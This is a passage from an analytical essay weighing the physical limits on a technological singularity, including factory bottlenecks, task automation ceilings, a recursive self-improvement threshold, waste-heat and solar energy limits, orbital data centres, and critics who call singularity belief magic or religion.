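Rodney Brooks makes a different objection in his essay on AI predictions. He argues that new technology spreads through the physical world much more slowly than software does, because people keep expensive equipment for a very long time. He regularly sees decades-old machines in factories, and even computers running a version of Windows from 1990. The US Air Force still flies B-52 bombers, the last of which left the factory in 1962, and expects to keep them until at least 2040.

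This is a strong objection to forecasts in which companies quickly replace their existing equipment. It is weaker against an industrial explosion, which adds new factories and can keep the old ones. After five doublings, the original equipment would be only about 3 per cent of the total, even if nobody had scrapped any. But the first doublings depend on existing mines, ports and power stations, and Brooks's observation is one reason to expect those doublings to be slow.

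The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how much more it can cost to make a product than to design it. By the end of 1945 the project had spent about $1.89 billion, according to Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history. The plants at Oak Ridge, which separated uranium, took 63 per cent of the money, and the plutonium plant at Hanford took 21 per cent. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs, took about 4 per cent.

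So a superintelligence that did all the work of Los Alamos instantly and for free would have saved only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost. It might have saved more by choosing which plants to build. Nobody knew which method of separating uranium would work, so the Americans built plants for three at once. The project still tested a bomb less than two and a half years after construction began at Oak Ridge. A determined government can build new industries within a few years, though not within days.

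### Tasks that nobody can automate

An industrial explosion may also slow down because machines can't do some of the work. Erdil and Besiroglu examine this objection with the same kind of formula as Körding and Marinescu's, but with many equally important tasks instead of two sectors. Each task starts with one unit of work. To calculate total output, they raise the amount of work in each task to the power p, average the results, and raise that average to the power 1/p. The exponent p corresponds to Körding and Marinescu's ρ and is negative. The more negative it is, the less an abundance of one task can make up for a shortage of another.

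Now suppose that machines do unlimited amounts of every task except for a fraction f. Because p is negative, the unlimited tasks contribute zero to the average. All the workers move to the remaining tasks, so each of these gets 1/f times as much work as before. Output then rises by a factor of at most

f^((1−p)/p)

For example, if f is 25 per cent and p is −2, unlimited machines for three-quarters of all tasks raise output only eightfold. Each of the tasks that machines can't do gets four times as much work, and 4⁻² is 1/16. These tasks are a quarter of the total, so the average over all tasks is 1/64, and raising that to the power −½ gives 8. With an f of 10 per cent and a p of −0.4, output can rise about 3,200-fold.

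The formula gives these ceilings for other values:

| Tasks that machines can't do | No substitution possible | p = −2 | p = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 8 | 128 |
| 10% | 10 | 32 | 3,200 |
| 5% | 20 | 89 | 36,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 | 10 million |

With the same formula, a sceptic can cite the eightfold ceiling to argue that even near-complete automation wouldn't transform the world beyond recognition, and an enthusiast can cite the 3,200-fold ceiling to argue that bottlenecks hardly matter. Nobody has measured p or f for an economy that doesn't exist yet. Körding and Marinescu's central estimate corresponds to a p of about −0.67, which lies between the two values in the table.

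Even the eightfold ceiling allows nearly eight years of growth at 30 per cent a year, a rate Erdil and Besiroglu count as explosive. They put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of the century at about even.

Binder reaches one of the numbers in the table more simply. If people still have to do one task in 20, he says, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because everyone who used to do the other 19 can switch to that one. This is the ceiling when no substitution is possible. He adds that by then people will probably have found a way to automate the last tasks. If so, the ceiling would rise quickly, but the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

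All these ceilings assume that workers can change jobs. If they can't, the eightfold ceiling falls to twofold and the 3,200-fold ceiling to about 320-fold. The formula also assumes unlimited automated work, which would require unlimited machines, materials and energy. It shows how much a shortage of workers would limit output, but a shortage of copper or electricity could limit it sooner.

### More designs than anyone can build

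AI research might speed up while factories can't keep pace with the designs it produces. Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences treats the two separately. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a number that shows whether improvements in AI lead to larger ones:

R = χa/σ

Here a measures how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later AI research, χ is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ measures how much harder further progress becomes. Suppose a small improvement could make later research 6 per cent more productive, but only half of that gain survives, and research becomes 2 per cent harder. R is then 0.5 × 6/2, or 1.5. When R is above 1, the effect of each improvement grows from one round of development to the next. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues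 independently found a closely related threshold.

Hiring more researchers or buying more chips speeds up progress in his basic model but leaves R unchanged. A lack of physical infrastructure can limit how much AI capability people can put to use, also without directly changing R. Advances in AI research could therefore drive further advances while the number of robots doubled only once a year. If factories could make a million robots a year, a better design would make each new robot more useful but wouldn't increase the number made. Physical headroom is the gap between what the infrastructure can support and what people already use. Once people have used it up, they have to wait for more factories.

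If research becomes much harder as AI approaches the limits of a method, σ rises until R drops below 1. Burtsev therefore expects that self-amplifying progress could be strong but temporary, unless a new approach extends those limits. He presents his numerical scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts.

In practice, the two kinds of growth are hard to separate. Burtsev shows that the effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of R in the time it takes to develop the next system, however productive the researchers are. If R is 1.5 and each system takes six months to develop, the effect can grow by at most 50 per cent every six months. If each new system needed a chip plant that took two years to build, the same growth would take at least two years.

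## Energy supply and waste heat

A chip plant or a robot factory can't run without a source of power. Some critics say believers in the singularity forget this because they confuse technology with energy, a confusion the critics call "magic."

### Technology is not a fuel

The American social critic James Howard Kunstler argues in *Too Much Magic* (2012) that a society addicted to oil is close to collapse. His 2007 Resilience column *Peak tech?* had already made the main point: "Energy and technology are not the same thing, not interchangeable or substitutable."

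John Michael Greer's review of Kunstler's book, Resilience's *The wrong kind of magic* (2012), mentions Google employees Kunstler had met who insisted that the crisis couldn't happen because "we've got technology". Greer says this is the magic of fairy tales, whose users never have to worry about how it works. Jack, for example, plants his beans without asking where the beanstalk gets its material overnight. An air conditioner seems just as effortless, but it stops working when a storm brings down the power lines.

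According to Paste, James Howard Kunstler's *Too Much Magic* attacks Kurzweil's enthusiasm for tiny machines and argues, in a chapter subtitled "Waiting for Santa Claus", that alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. Kunstler expects a future with much less energy, far fewer people and a pause in innovation.

Kunstler's point that technology can't replace energy follows from a physical law. No generator will ever create energy out of nothing, as the physicist Christopher Baird (2013) writes in *When will the technological singularity occur?* But Kunstler's forecast of decline is about supply. In the VICE interview *A Quick Breakdown of the Collapse of Western Society*, he compares Texas oil wells of about 1930 with modern shale wells. The old wells cost $400,000 in today's money and produced thousands of barrels a day for decades. The new ones cost $6 million to $12 million, average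 80 barrels a day and lose more than half their output after the first year. Even so, American oil production has roughly doubled since his book came out. Technology can give people access to energy they couldn't use before, as a solar panel does with light that would otherwise only warm the roof.

The chemist Ugo Bardi makes a similar charge against AI in The Seneca Effect's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of *The Last Economy* (2025) by Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI. According to Bardi, Mostaque assumes throughout that intelligence removes material limits, and never treats energy, copper, lithium or cooling water as a problem. Bardi answers that no amount of cleverness changes the arithmetic of a finite planet. That is true, but the arithmetic requires figures for how much of each resource the planet has and how fast people use it, and his review gives neither.

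Bardi's other objection does rest on physics. Mostaque writes that a logical operation in a modern chip takes trillions of times less energy than one in the brain. Bardi puts a signal between two brain cells at about 10⁻¹⁴ joules. A trillionth of that is about 10⁻²⁶ joules, some five orders of magnitude below Landauer's limit for erasing a bit, so no ordinary chip could do it. Bardi adds that the brain is more efficient than the chip. Which is more efficient depends on what counts as an operation, but Mostaque's "trillions" is wrong either way. By the figures given earlier, a single switch in a processor uses about a thousandth as much energy as Bardi's brain signal, while a FLOP on an H100 uses about 70 times as much.

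### The heat limit

Using energy also produces heat. A car turns the energy in its petrol into heat in the engine, brakes, tyres and air, and a data centre turns practically all its electricity into heat. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space. The power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the planet has to become warmer to lose more heat.

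Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive the warming from this law. Their formula amounts to

ΔT = T[(1 + P/S)^(1/4) − 1]

where T is the Earth's present average temperature, about 288 degrees above absolute zero, P is the power people get from fuel or nuclear reactions, and S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs. People use about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), and the Earth absorbs about 120,000.

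If people used 12,000 terawatts, a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, the Earth would have to radiate 1.1 times as much as it does now. The fourth root of 1.1 is 1.024, so the temperature would rise by 2.4 per cent of 288 K, or about 7 °C. The table gives the warming at other levels of use and the time it would take to reach them from today's 20 terawatts.

| Energy use (terawatts) | Warming | At 2.3% growth a year | Doubling every year |
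|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 °C | now | now |
| 1,200 | 0.7 °C | 180 years | 6 years |
| 12,000 | 7 °C | 281 years | 9 years |
| 120,000 (all absorbed sunlight) | 54 °C | 383 years | 12.5 years |
| 218,000 | 85 °C (water boils) | 409 years | 13.4 years |

The 2.3 per cent figure comes from the physicist Tom Murphy's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), published on Do the Math. He notes that American energy use has grown by about 2.9 per cent a year since 1650, and lowers this to 2.3 per cent so that energy use grows tenfold each century. A later article from UC San Diego reports his calculation that, at this rate, the Earth's surface would reach boiling point in just over 400 years. Murphy calls the assumptions behind his analysis "deeply flawed" and says that this is the point, because growth at this rate can't continue.

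The formula leaves out changes in clouds, ice and water vapour, so the real warming would probably be greater. Balbi and Lingam checked it against a climate simulation of the heat that people in the continental United States and western Europe might release in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

Waste heat has a tiny effect at present. Spread over the whole planet, the heat from human energy use comes to 0.04 watts per square metre, while the greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7. Neither cutting emissions to zero nor using fusion would remove the heat limit. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates how much energy fusion could release from the oceans' deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. At today's rate of use, that energy would last 25 billion years. People with working fusion reactors would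 reach the heat limit long before they ran out of fuel.

Solar power adds less heat than burning fuel, because the sunlight would arrive anyway. But panels are usually darker than the ground beneath them, so they absorb more of it. For example, a panel might reflect 10 per cent of the light where the ground would have reflected 30. If a fifth of the light the panel absorbs becomes electricity, the Earth gains about 1.1 watts of extra heat for each watt of electricity. A power station that burns fuel at 40 per cent efficiency adds 2.5 watts. Over dark ground or water, the panel might add none.

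But solar power on Earth also has a limit. Murphy calculates that covering all the land with panels of 20 per cent efficiency would deliver about 7,000 terawatts, or 350 times what people use today. At 2.3 per cent growth, demand would reach that level in nearly 260 years. If energy use doubled every year, it would take eight and a half years. If it doubled every 16 days, as in Binder's estimate, it would take less than five months.

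### Two forecasts about AI and heat

Nachtrieb and Smith conclude that AI could heat the Earth to the boiling point of water within 67 years. They apply the recent growth rate of data centres, 15 per cent a year, to all the energy the world uses, starting at once. But data centres account for only about 0.3 per cent of that energy, and the rest has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year. If only data centres grow by 15 per cent a year, the same method gives about 106 years. Nachtrieb and Smith also start from the temperature the Earth would have without a greenhouse effect, but correcting this brings the date forward by only four or five years.

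Because the growth is exponential, such mistakes change their conclusion fairly little, and a century is still short. The weak assumption is that 15 per cent growth would last that long. They list reasons why it might not, including the price of electricity and more efficient computers. The paper calls collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step". Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which plans to put data centres in orbit.

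Zhu and Zhu (2026) go further in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, saying that heat will be the main bottleneck for AI within decades if computing keeps growing exponentially. They define a maximum rate at which the Earth can shed heat before its ecosystems collapse, but never give it a value. They also claim that the planet is already radiating close to this maximum. But by the formula above, each degree of warming lets it radiate about 1,700 terawatts more, which is over 80 times the power people use. Zhu and Zhu may be right that ecosystems can fail suddenly, but without a value for the maximum, nobody can tell whether AI would reach it in 20 years or 200.

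Their claim can be tested against the table. Data centres now draw around 60 gigawatts, or 0.06 terawatts. Growing by 15 per cent a year, they would take about 70 years to reach 1,200 terawatts and warm the Earth by 0.7 °C. If they doubled every year, they would take about 14 years, so faster growth from an intelligence explosion would make Zhu and Zhu's forecast more plausible.

They also suggest that AI could reduce total heat by running the economy better, for instance by planning efficient shipping routes. They illustrate this with a joule of computing that saves ten joules elsewhere, but offer no measurement to support the figure. They admit that people might use the saved energy for more growth.

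### What limits data centres today

The 60 gigawatts is a rough figure. According to the International Energy Agency data in Nachtrieb and Smith, data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, which is a little over 50 gigawatts on average. Another year of 15 per cent growth would have brought this to around 60 in 2025. Nachtrieb and Smith attribute all of this power to AI, but data centres also store photographs, stream films and process payments.

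Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (May 2026) says demand for data centres may more than double by 2030. The main obstacle it describes is connecting to the grid, which can take up to five years in many parts of the United States. Companies have responded by installing their own gas turbines, but turbine makers now have backlogs of several years. Local opposition had blocked or delayed an estimated $98 billion of American projects by mid-2025.

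Forethought doesn't think any of these obstacles is decisive. Turbine makers can expand, and companies can combine gas with solar panels and batteries if they pay more. Elon Musk's xAI got its Memphis data centre running in 122 days, partly by generating power on site. The obstacles are all resource limits. They can delay a project by years, which matters to anyone who expects a singularity by a particular date, but they don't affect how much heat the planet can radiate.

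More efficient chips would also let computing grow without using more power. If engineers closed the roughly million-fold efficiency gap between an H100 and Landauer's limit, computing could double about 20 times on the same power supply.

### Moving computers into orbit

Data centres in orbit could avoid both the grid and the heat limit on Earth. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to fly tight clusters of satellites carrying its AI chips. SpaceX has since asked for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, and Musk has said that space will be the cheapest place for AI "within two years, maybe three".

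The attraction is sunlight. In an orbit that stays above the line between day and night, a panel produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. Forethought compares the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre over five years, including $25.6 billion for the computers in every case:

| Location | Power supply or launch price | Cost (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
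| Earth | Grid | 37.6 |
| Earth | Own solar panels and gas | 36.8 |
| Earth | Off-grid, with batteries for full backup | 42.5 |
| Orbit | $250 per kilogram | 48.2 |
| Orbit | $100 per kilogram | 35.0 |
| Orbit | $50 per kilogram | 30.3 |

Launching a kilogram now costs about $1,500. One of Forethought's scenarios uses 1,095 launches of 150 tons each to put four gigawatts into orbit, or about 40,000 tons per gigawatt. At today's price, the launches alone would cost $60 billion per gigawatt, more than twice as much as the computers. Reducing the price to $100 per kilogram depends on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, flying about ten times before it wears out. By early 2026 Starship had made 11 flights, but SpaceX had not yet recovered and reused the upper stage, the part that reaches orbit. The two cheapest estimates also assume lighter equipment than data centres use on the ground.

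In space, the solar panels needed to supply a gigawatt would be larger than the radiators needed to shed it as heat, although people often name cooling as the fatal problem because there is no air or water to carry heat away. Zhu and Zhu warn of radiators spanning several square kilometres, which is about right. A surface at 30 °C that radiates well from both sides gives off about 860 watts per square metre, so a gigawatt needs at least 1.2 square kilometres, and somewhat more once sunlight and the Earth's warmth are counted. Solar panels of 20 per cent efficiency would need 3.7 square kilometres to supply the same gigawatt.

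Weight is the harder part. The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram. Forethought thinks carbon-fibre panels running at higher temperatures could shed about 175, but nobody has flown radiators like that on this scale. Without an improvement on the old design, Forethought estimates that a gigawatt would cost $3.5 billion more at $100 per kilogram. Orbit would then be slightly more expensive than the ground.

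Broken chips add to the cost of an orbiting data centre, since no technician can replace them. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 chips. From this, Forethought derives a failure rate of about 9 per cent a year, at which an orbiting data centre would lose 38 per cent of its computing in five years. Links between satellites are also currently too slow for training the largest models, though not for answering users' questions. A reader of *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks its estimates are still too favourable to orbit, because $4 billion has to pay for many propulsion systems, batteries and laser links.

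Forethought concludes that orbit probably won't hold a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030 but could receive much of the new capacity during the 2030s, assuming AI hasn't transformed the economy by then. That seems reasonable if launch prices fall as Forethought expects.

Moving computing into orbit would do much less to ease the heat limit. Zhu and Zhu point out that rockets release heat too. This is a small objection, because the fuel burned to launch 40,000 tons gives off about as much heat as a one-gigawatt data centre does in five months. Scale is the main difficulty, because moving 1,200 terawatts of computing into orbit would take about 50 billion tons of equipment and over 300 million launches. An industry that large would have to get its materials from the Moon, the asteroids or a planet like Mercury, and nobody has built a factory on any of them.

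### How much growth there is room for

Energy limits barely constrain Good's and Vinge's versions of the singularity, which mainly need more computing. Data centres could use 20,000 times as much power as they do now before they warmed the Earth by 0.7 °C. Chips near Landauer's limit would also do a million times as much computing per joule. Together, these increases would allow twenty billion times as much computing as today. Even if engineers achieved only a thousandfold gain in efficiency and power supplies grew only a hundredfold, computing would still grow 100,000-fold. This growth is physically possible, though slow grid connections can delay it.

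An industrial explosion has less room to grow before it reaches energy limits. Suppose a robot industry starts with 20 gigawatts, a thousandth of the power people use today, and its consumption doubles along with its output. After 18 doublings it would need about 5,000 terawatts, most of what solar panels covering all the land could supply. After 20 doublings it would need about 21,000 terawatts, and if the extra power came from fusion, the waste heat would warm the Earth by roughly 12 °C. So the industry could grow several hundred thousandfold, enough to transform the world, before it had to become more efficient, move into space or stop growing.

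Kurzweil's last stage, in which intelligence spreads through the universe, requires energy from beyond the Earth. Limits on energy delay this stage until machines can mine and build in space, and the work described earlier on taking Mercury apart suggests that the Sun could power it. But energy limits do rule out endless exponential growth. After 44 doublings, today's energy use would equal the Sun's entire output. If energy use doubled every year, this would take 44 years, and the next doubling would require the output of a second star, but the nearest one is more than four light years away.

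## Why critics call the singularity magic or religion, and what the label proves

Some critics, including Kunstler, dispute the figures for energy and materials and also call belief in the singularity a kind of magic or religion. They think this explains why so many believers never work out the figures. The strength of the charge depends on what they mean by "magic".

### Technology without the work

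Anthropologists have trouble defining "magic". The encyclopedia entry *Magic* (Benussi, 2019) loosely defines it as techniques for getting some advantage by manipulating invisible forces that science doesn't recognise. The singularity argument isn't magic in this sense, because its machines would run on electricity. The word also has a history as an insult. The ancient Greeks used it for the practices of priests in Persia, their great enemy, and Victorian scholars such as James Frazer treated magic as a failed attempt at science.

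Anthropologists who lived with people who practised magic took it more seriously. In the 1930s Edward Evans-Pritchard studied the Azande, in what is now South Sudan. When a building collapsed and killed somebody, the Azande knew that termites had weakened its supports. They used witchcraft to explain why the collapse had killed that person and not another. Bronisław Malinowski found that the Trobriand Islanders, who live off New Guinea, used no magic when they fished in the safe lagoon and a great deal when they fished in the open sea. He concluded that people use magic when they face danger and uncertainty.

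The British anthropologist Alfred Gell, in *The Technology of Enchantment and the Enchantment of Technology* (1992), argued that magic has much to do with work. He saw magic as the ideal technology, one that delivers the product without labour, delay or risk. A gardener growing yams, for example, can always imagine getting the same harvest without the labour. Gell called this imagined case the "magic-standard" and thought people judge real techniques by how close they come to it. In Trobriand myths, a flying canoe instantly makes a voyage that is slow and dangerous in a real canoe, and Trobriand garden spells describe a garden where nothing goes wrong.

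He adds in a note that modern companies pursue a similar goal. They try to produce goods at no cost, but they leave other people with unemployment, exhausted resources and pollution that never appear on the companies' balance sheets.

Clarke's magic is different, because it depends on what an observer can understand. Gell describes something similar. When he was about eleven, a matchstick model of Salisbury Cathedral impressed him far more than the cathedral did. He knew all about matches and glue, but he couldn't imagine the skill and patience it had taken to build the model. Brooks objects that nobody knows the limits of magic, so no observation can refute a claim about it.

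Gell's meaning best fits the charge that the singularity argument ignores matter, energy and time, because that charge is about the resources a technology would need. It also lets critics check a proposed machine by asking what it would use up. A molecular factory may never work, but it would need electricity, so it is not magic in Gell's sense. In Clarke's sense, calling a technology magic is no objection to it, since a computer would have been magic to Archimedes. Brooks's meaning fits only believers whose claims nothing could refute.

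Gell's "cost", however, is mainly human effort. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Magic?*, the anthropologists Thomas and Veldhuis apply his idea to AI. They call creating a superhuman machine that builds its own successors a magical endeavour, because it would no longer need our skill, knowledge or labour. But a dishwasher that saves labour still uses water and electricity, and an economy run by robots might need no human effort and still run out of iodine. An enthusiast who says that goods will be free and a critic who says that nothing is free may therefore both be right, because the enthusiast is counting hours of work and the critic is counting materials.

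People can also easily confuse the energy needed to make one product with the energy needed to make all of them. If each robot takes a thousandth of the energy it did before, but factories make a million times as many, they use a thousand times as much energy in total.

Thomas and Veldhuis quote another remark of Gell's, that inventors often get their results by attempting feats people had considered magical. For example, people now fly between islands, as in the Trobriand myth, but their aircraft need fuel, runways and mechanics, which the myth left out.

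Thomas and Veldhuis report a warning from the anthropologist M. C. Elish and the technology researcher danah boyd that comparing AI to magic plays down the labour, knowledge and physical resources that go into AI systems. A critic who uses the word to complain about neglected requirements can therefore hide them too, and should say what they are.

### Revelation and the robots

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, thinks people find the singularity attractive because it follows an old religious pattern. For his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life, and compared ancient texts with books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In texts such as the Book of Revelation, good people suffer in a corrupt world that God will soon replace with a perfect one, where they will live for ever in glorified bodies. In Moravec's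 and Kurzweil's books, people suffer because their brains learn slowly and their bodies die, but technology will soon produce a new world where they will live for ever as software. Moravec and Kurzweil also expect to bring back the dead by simulating them.

Geraci and Robinson (2019) add a parallel in timing in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God creates the New Jerusalem. In the technological version, technology first makes a paradise on Earth, and machine life replaces biological life only later. They also acknowledge Syed Mustafa Ali's criticism that Geraci's account leaves out the history and politics of race and colonialism.

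Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, surveyed robotics enthusiasts to find out how far these ideas had spread, and found that 30 per cent had read at least one of the books. He recruited them partly through a robotics website, so they may not be typical. Many people at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, said they had never discussed such claims. But Kurzweil spoke to the US Congress in support of nanotechnology research, and a 2007 congressional report cited him and discussed the singularity. Geraci argues that the ideas influence funding and public expectations whether or not they are plausible.

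The parallels are strong for Kurzweil and Moravec but much weaker for Good, whose intelligence explosion involves no uploaded minds or resurrection. Geraci also makes a stronger claim, that these hopes come from Jewish and Christian beliefs, which is hard to establish from similarities between texts alone. He supports it by comparing the West with Japan, where Shinto priests held rituals for new factory robots and popular books about robots developed differently. But people in many cultures have wanted to escape death. The first emperor of China sent expeditions to look for an elixir of immortality two centuries before Christianity existed.

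### History with a destination

Michael Bess objects that Kurzweil treats history like an acorn growing into an oak, with every stage leading towards an end that was there from the start. The philosopher Hegel thought of history as the divine Spirit returning to itself, and the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected mind to fill the universe. Bess finds the same plot in Kurzweil. He understands its appeal, because it gives meaning to suffering that otherwise seems senseless. His evidence is Kurzweil's book and the history of such ideas.

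Bess says that nobody could verify or refute a story like this without seeing the whole of history from outside. That is true of the claim that the universe has a purpose. But Kurzweil also predicts a singularity around 2045, which anyone alive then can check, and that prediction could succeed or fail whether or not the universe has a purpose.

Bess also complains that Kurzweil has no sense of the tragic, and this is a stronger objection to the forecast. In October 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev came close to a nuclear war that could have stopped technological progress for a very long time. If progress could have stopped then, it was not inevitable, and a chart of computing speeds can't show that it has become inevitable since.

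The American historian Henry Adams turned a growth curve into a law of history before Kurzweil did, as the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini describe in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). In 1904, Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling, and he derived a "Law of Acceleration" that he later extended to thought. He predicted that by 2025 or earlier, progress would look like "a straight line to infinity". That did not happen, although AI did advance quickly in 2025.

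### Money and mystery

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, writes about technology billionaires who fund the pursuit of superintelligence, space colonies and an escape from death. Becker calls their outlook an ideology of technological salvation. He argues that it reduces every problem to a technical one, which suits people who sell technology, and justifies endless growth, which suits their companies. It also promises a way past every limit, including death.

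Becker uses interviews and the billionaires' own statements, and he checks some of the plans against science. Mars, for example, has almost no air, dangerous radiation and poisonous soil, which is reason to think that a colony would be extremely difficult. Knowing who would profit from a colony doesn't show how difficult it would be, though it may explain why its promoters talk so little about these problems.

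In *Enchanted Determinism* (2020), Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford examine how researchers and commentators write about existing AI. They describe a habit of claiming both that deep learning, the method behind most current AI, makes more accurate predictions than any human and that nobody can explain how it makes them. Together the claims make the system sound infallible and mysterious. The paper covers three cases: programs that play games, images altered to fool a classifier, and an attempt to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Campolo and Crawford worry mainly that the makers of a system beyond explanation can avoid answering for what it does.

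This is closer to Clarke's meaning of magic than to Gell's. It may help explain the singularity's appeal, since people who can't see how a machine works may not think to ask what it can't do. But they can find out without a full explanation, just as a driver who knows nothing about engines can measure how far a car goes on a full tank.

### Two readings of the same limits

Fisher and Severini divide the debate between "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "sceptics", who don't. They think the two sides disagree mainly about how technology changes history, and only secondarily about the technology itself. Some transformationalists think the transformation is inevitable, while others, such as Nick Bostrom, think it is only likely. Some sceptics make rival forecasts, and others doubt that anyone can forecast so far ahead. Fisher and Severini use both sides' published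 arguments to trace the dispute to three questions that they say science can't settle.

One question is whether anything non-biological can be intelligent, and whether we could tell. Philosophers such as John Searle have argued that computers don't really understand anything. This matters a great deal for uploading minds, but much less for an intelligence explosion. A pocket calculator gets sums right without understanding arithmetic, and if a machine without understanding designed better chips, they would still work.

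People also disagree about how far ahead it makes sense to predict. Kurzweil extends his curves back to the Big Bang and forward to an intelligent universe. The economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

The last question is whether innovations will appear faster than bottlenecks. If bottlenecks appear faster, technology stagnates. If the two appear at the same rate, growth stays steady. If innovations appear faster, each one makes the next easier, and a singularity follows.

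These questions help explain why people can accept the same number and draw opposite conclusions from it. For example, AI chips are roughly a million times less efficient than Landauer's limit allows. Someone who expects innovation to overcome bottlenecks can see this gap as room for improvement, while someone who doesn't can see it as a long list of unsolved engineering problems, without either of them getting the physics wrong.

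Kurzweil has a similar quarrel with Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data he used. Modis says every kind of growth under competition follows an S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take, which can't be determined from the existing part of the curve.

But Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that these questions have no scientific answers. Their three futures roughly match an exponent below 1, equal to 1 or above 1 in the growth equation discussed earlier, and Cunningham and colleagues have begun to estimate whether AI research has crossed the threshold of 1. The estimate is poor, but more data could improve it. Anyone who finds a missing cost can also correct Binder's figures for how fast factories could multiply. Views of history influence forecasts most where such measurements are lacking, as when somebody extends a trend by decades.

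Someone can expect AGI soon without believing that technology will keep progressing exponentially, although critics say otherwise. If AI were already close to human ability, steady progress would be enough to get there. How the rate of progress changes over time matters much more for what happens afterwards.

### What the label proves

A belief can resemble religion and still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had grown from a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted his theory because it sounded like the Book of Genesis. In 1964 radio astronomers detected the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe, and nearly all physicists came to accept that the universe had expanded from that hot state.

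A belief can also be useful to investors and still be true. In the 1840s, promoters of British railways had strong reasons to exaggerate, and many people who bought shares lost money. But the companies built thousands of miles of track, and the railways changed the country.

These facts can weaken some of the evidence for a belief. If the head of an AI company would announce that superintelligence is near whether or not it was, the announcement is not evidence for or against the claim. Similarly, if people are drawn to stories of salvation regardless of the evidence, we can learn little from such a story's popularity about whether it will come true.

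Surveys of experts can suffer from the same problem. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of when AI would match humans. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised. Many of them probably already took the idea seriously, so their answers partly restated that belief. This makes the surveys weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that the experts were wrong.

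In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci tries to use the religious parallel as evidence. He says that no apocalyptic vision has ever come true, so there is little reason to believe the latest. The strength of this argument depends on which predictions we compare the singularity with. Prophecies of a new world have all failed, but about half of the long-expected inventions on Clarke's list now exist, and the singularity has something in common with both groups. The historical record also cannot include a fulfilled prophecy that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to record it.

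Geraci sees that the parallel is incomplete. Kurzweil and Moravec cite measurable progress in computing, which he considers at least more promising than a vision in the night. His better objections don't depend on the comparison with religion. They are that Kurzweil and Moravec's projections leave out surprises, economic realities and limited resources.

Kurzweil has given different answers to the charge of religion. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." In his 2005 book he accepted apparent similarities to religion, but said he had started studying trends to work out when to launch his inventions. His charts of computing support this account but not his claim that the universe is destined to wake up, and he has called his own work a spiritual quest. Organised transhumanists, who want to overcome human limits through technology, generally describe their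 groups as scientific or philosophical. Geraci still counts them as religious, but his definition covers any attempt to work out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman, which would make a good deal of philosophy religious too.

The label is most useful as a hint about where to look for mistakes. Utrecht University's *Magical technology and the colonialism vanish trick*, which is about technology for fighting climate change, argues that what magical thinking leads people to ignore matters more than who thinks magically. According to Bardi, Mostaque ignores material limits, whereas Binder includes them in his estimates of industrial growth. If both men expect machines to transform the world, that expectation alone can't explain why people overlook the limits.

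### The same habit among sceptics

Sceptics sometimes treat a difficult thing as impossible, which is the opposite of assuming that a possible thing takes no effort. IEEE Spectrum's contents page, for example, presented Jones's engineering objections to tiny medical robots as a claim about the laws of physics. According to Geraci, most contributors to the magazine's 2008 special report agreed that a computer could in principle equal the human brain, but nearly all of them thought this was centuries away at the earliest. Eighteen years later nobody has proved them wrong, but their estimate looks much less likely to be right than it did then.

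Sceptics, like enthusiasts, can put too much trust in a curve. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the growth of internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent of the population, though he warned that this figure was only notional. He was right about the shape of the curve, but use in the United States has passed 90 per cent. Fisher and Severini think an S-curve makes sense for a percentage, which can't exceed 100, but is much harder to justify for the whole of technology.

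Academic sceptics have often declined to discuss the singularity. Fisher and Severini partly blame historians and social scientists for the debate's low quality, because these scholars dismissed questions about the distant future and left them to people in the technology industry.

If a critic claims that some bottleneck will always turn up but doesn't say what it is or how long it will last, no amount of progress can refute the claim, because the bottleneck may always come later. Brooks found the same fault in his opponents. Hotz's objection that a chip takes three months to make is much better, because anyone can check whether it still does.
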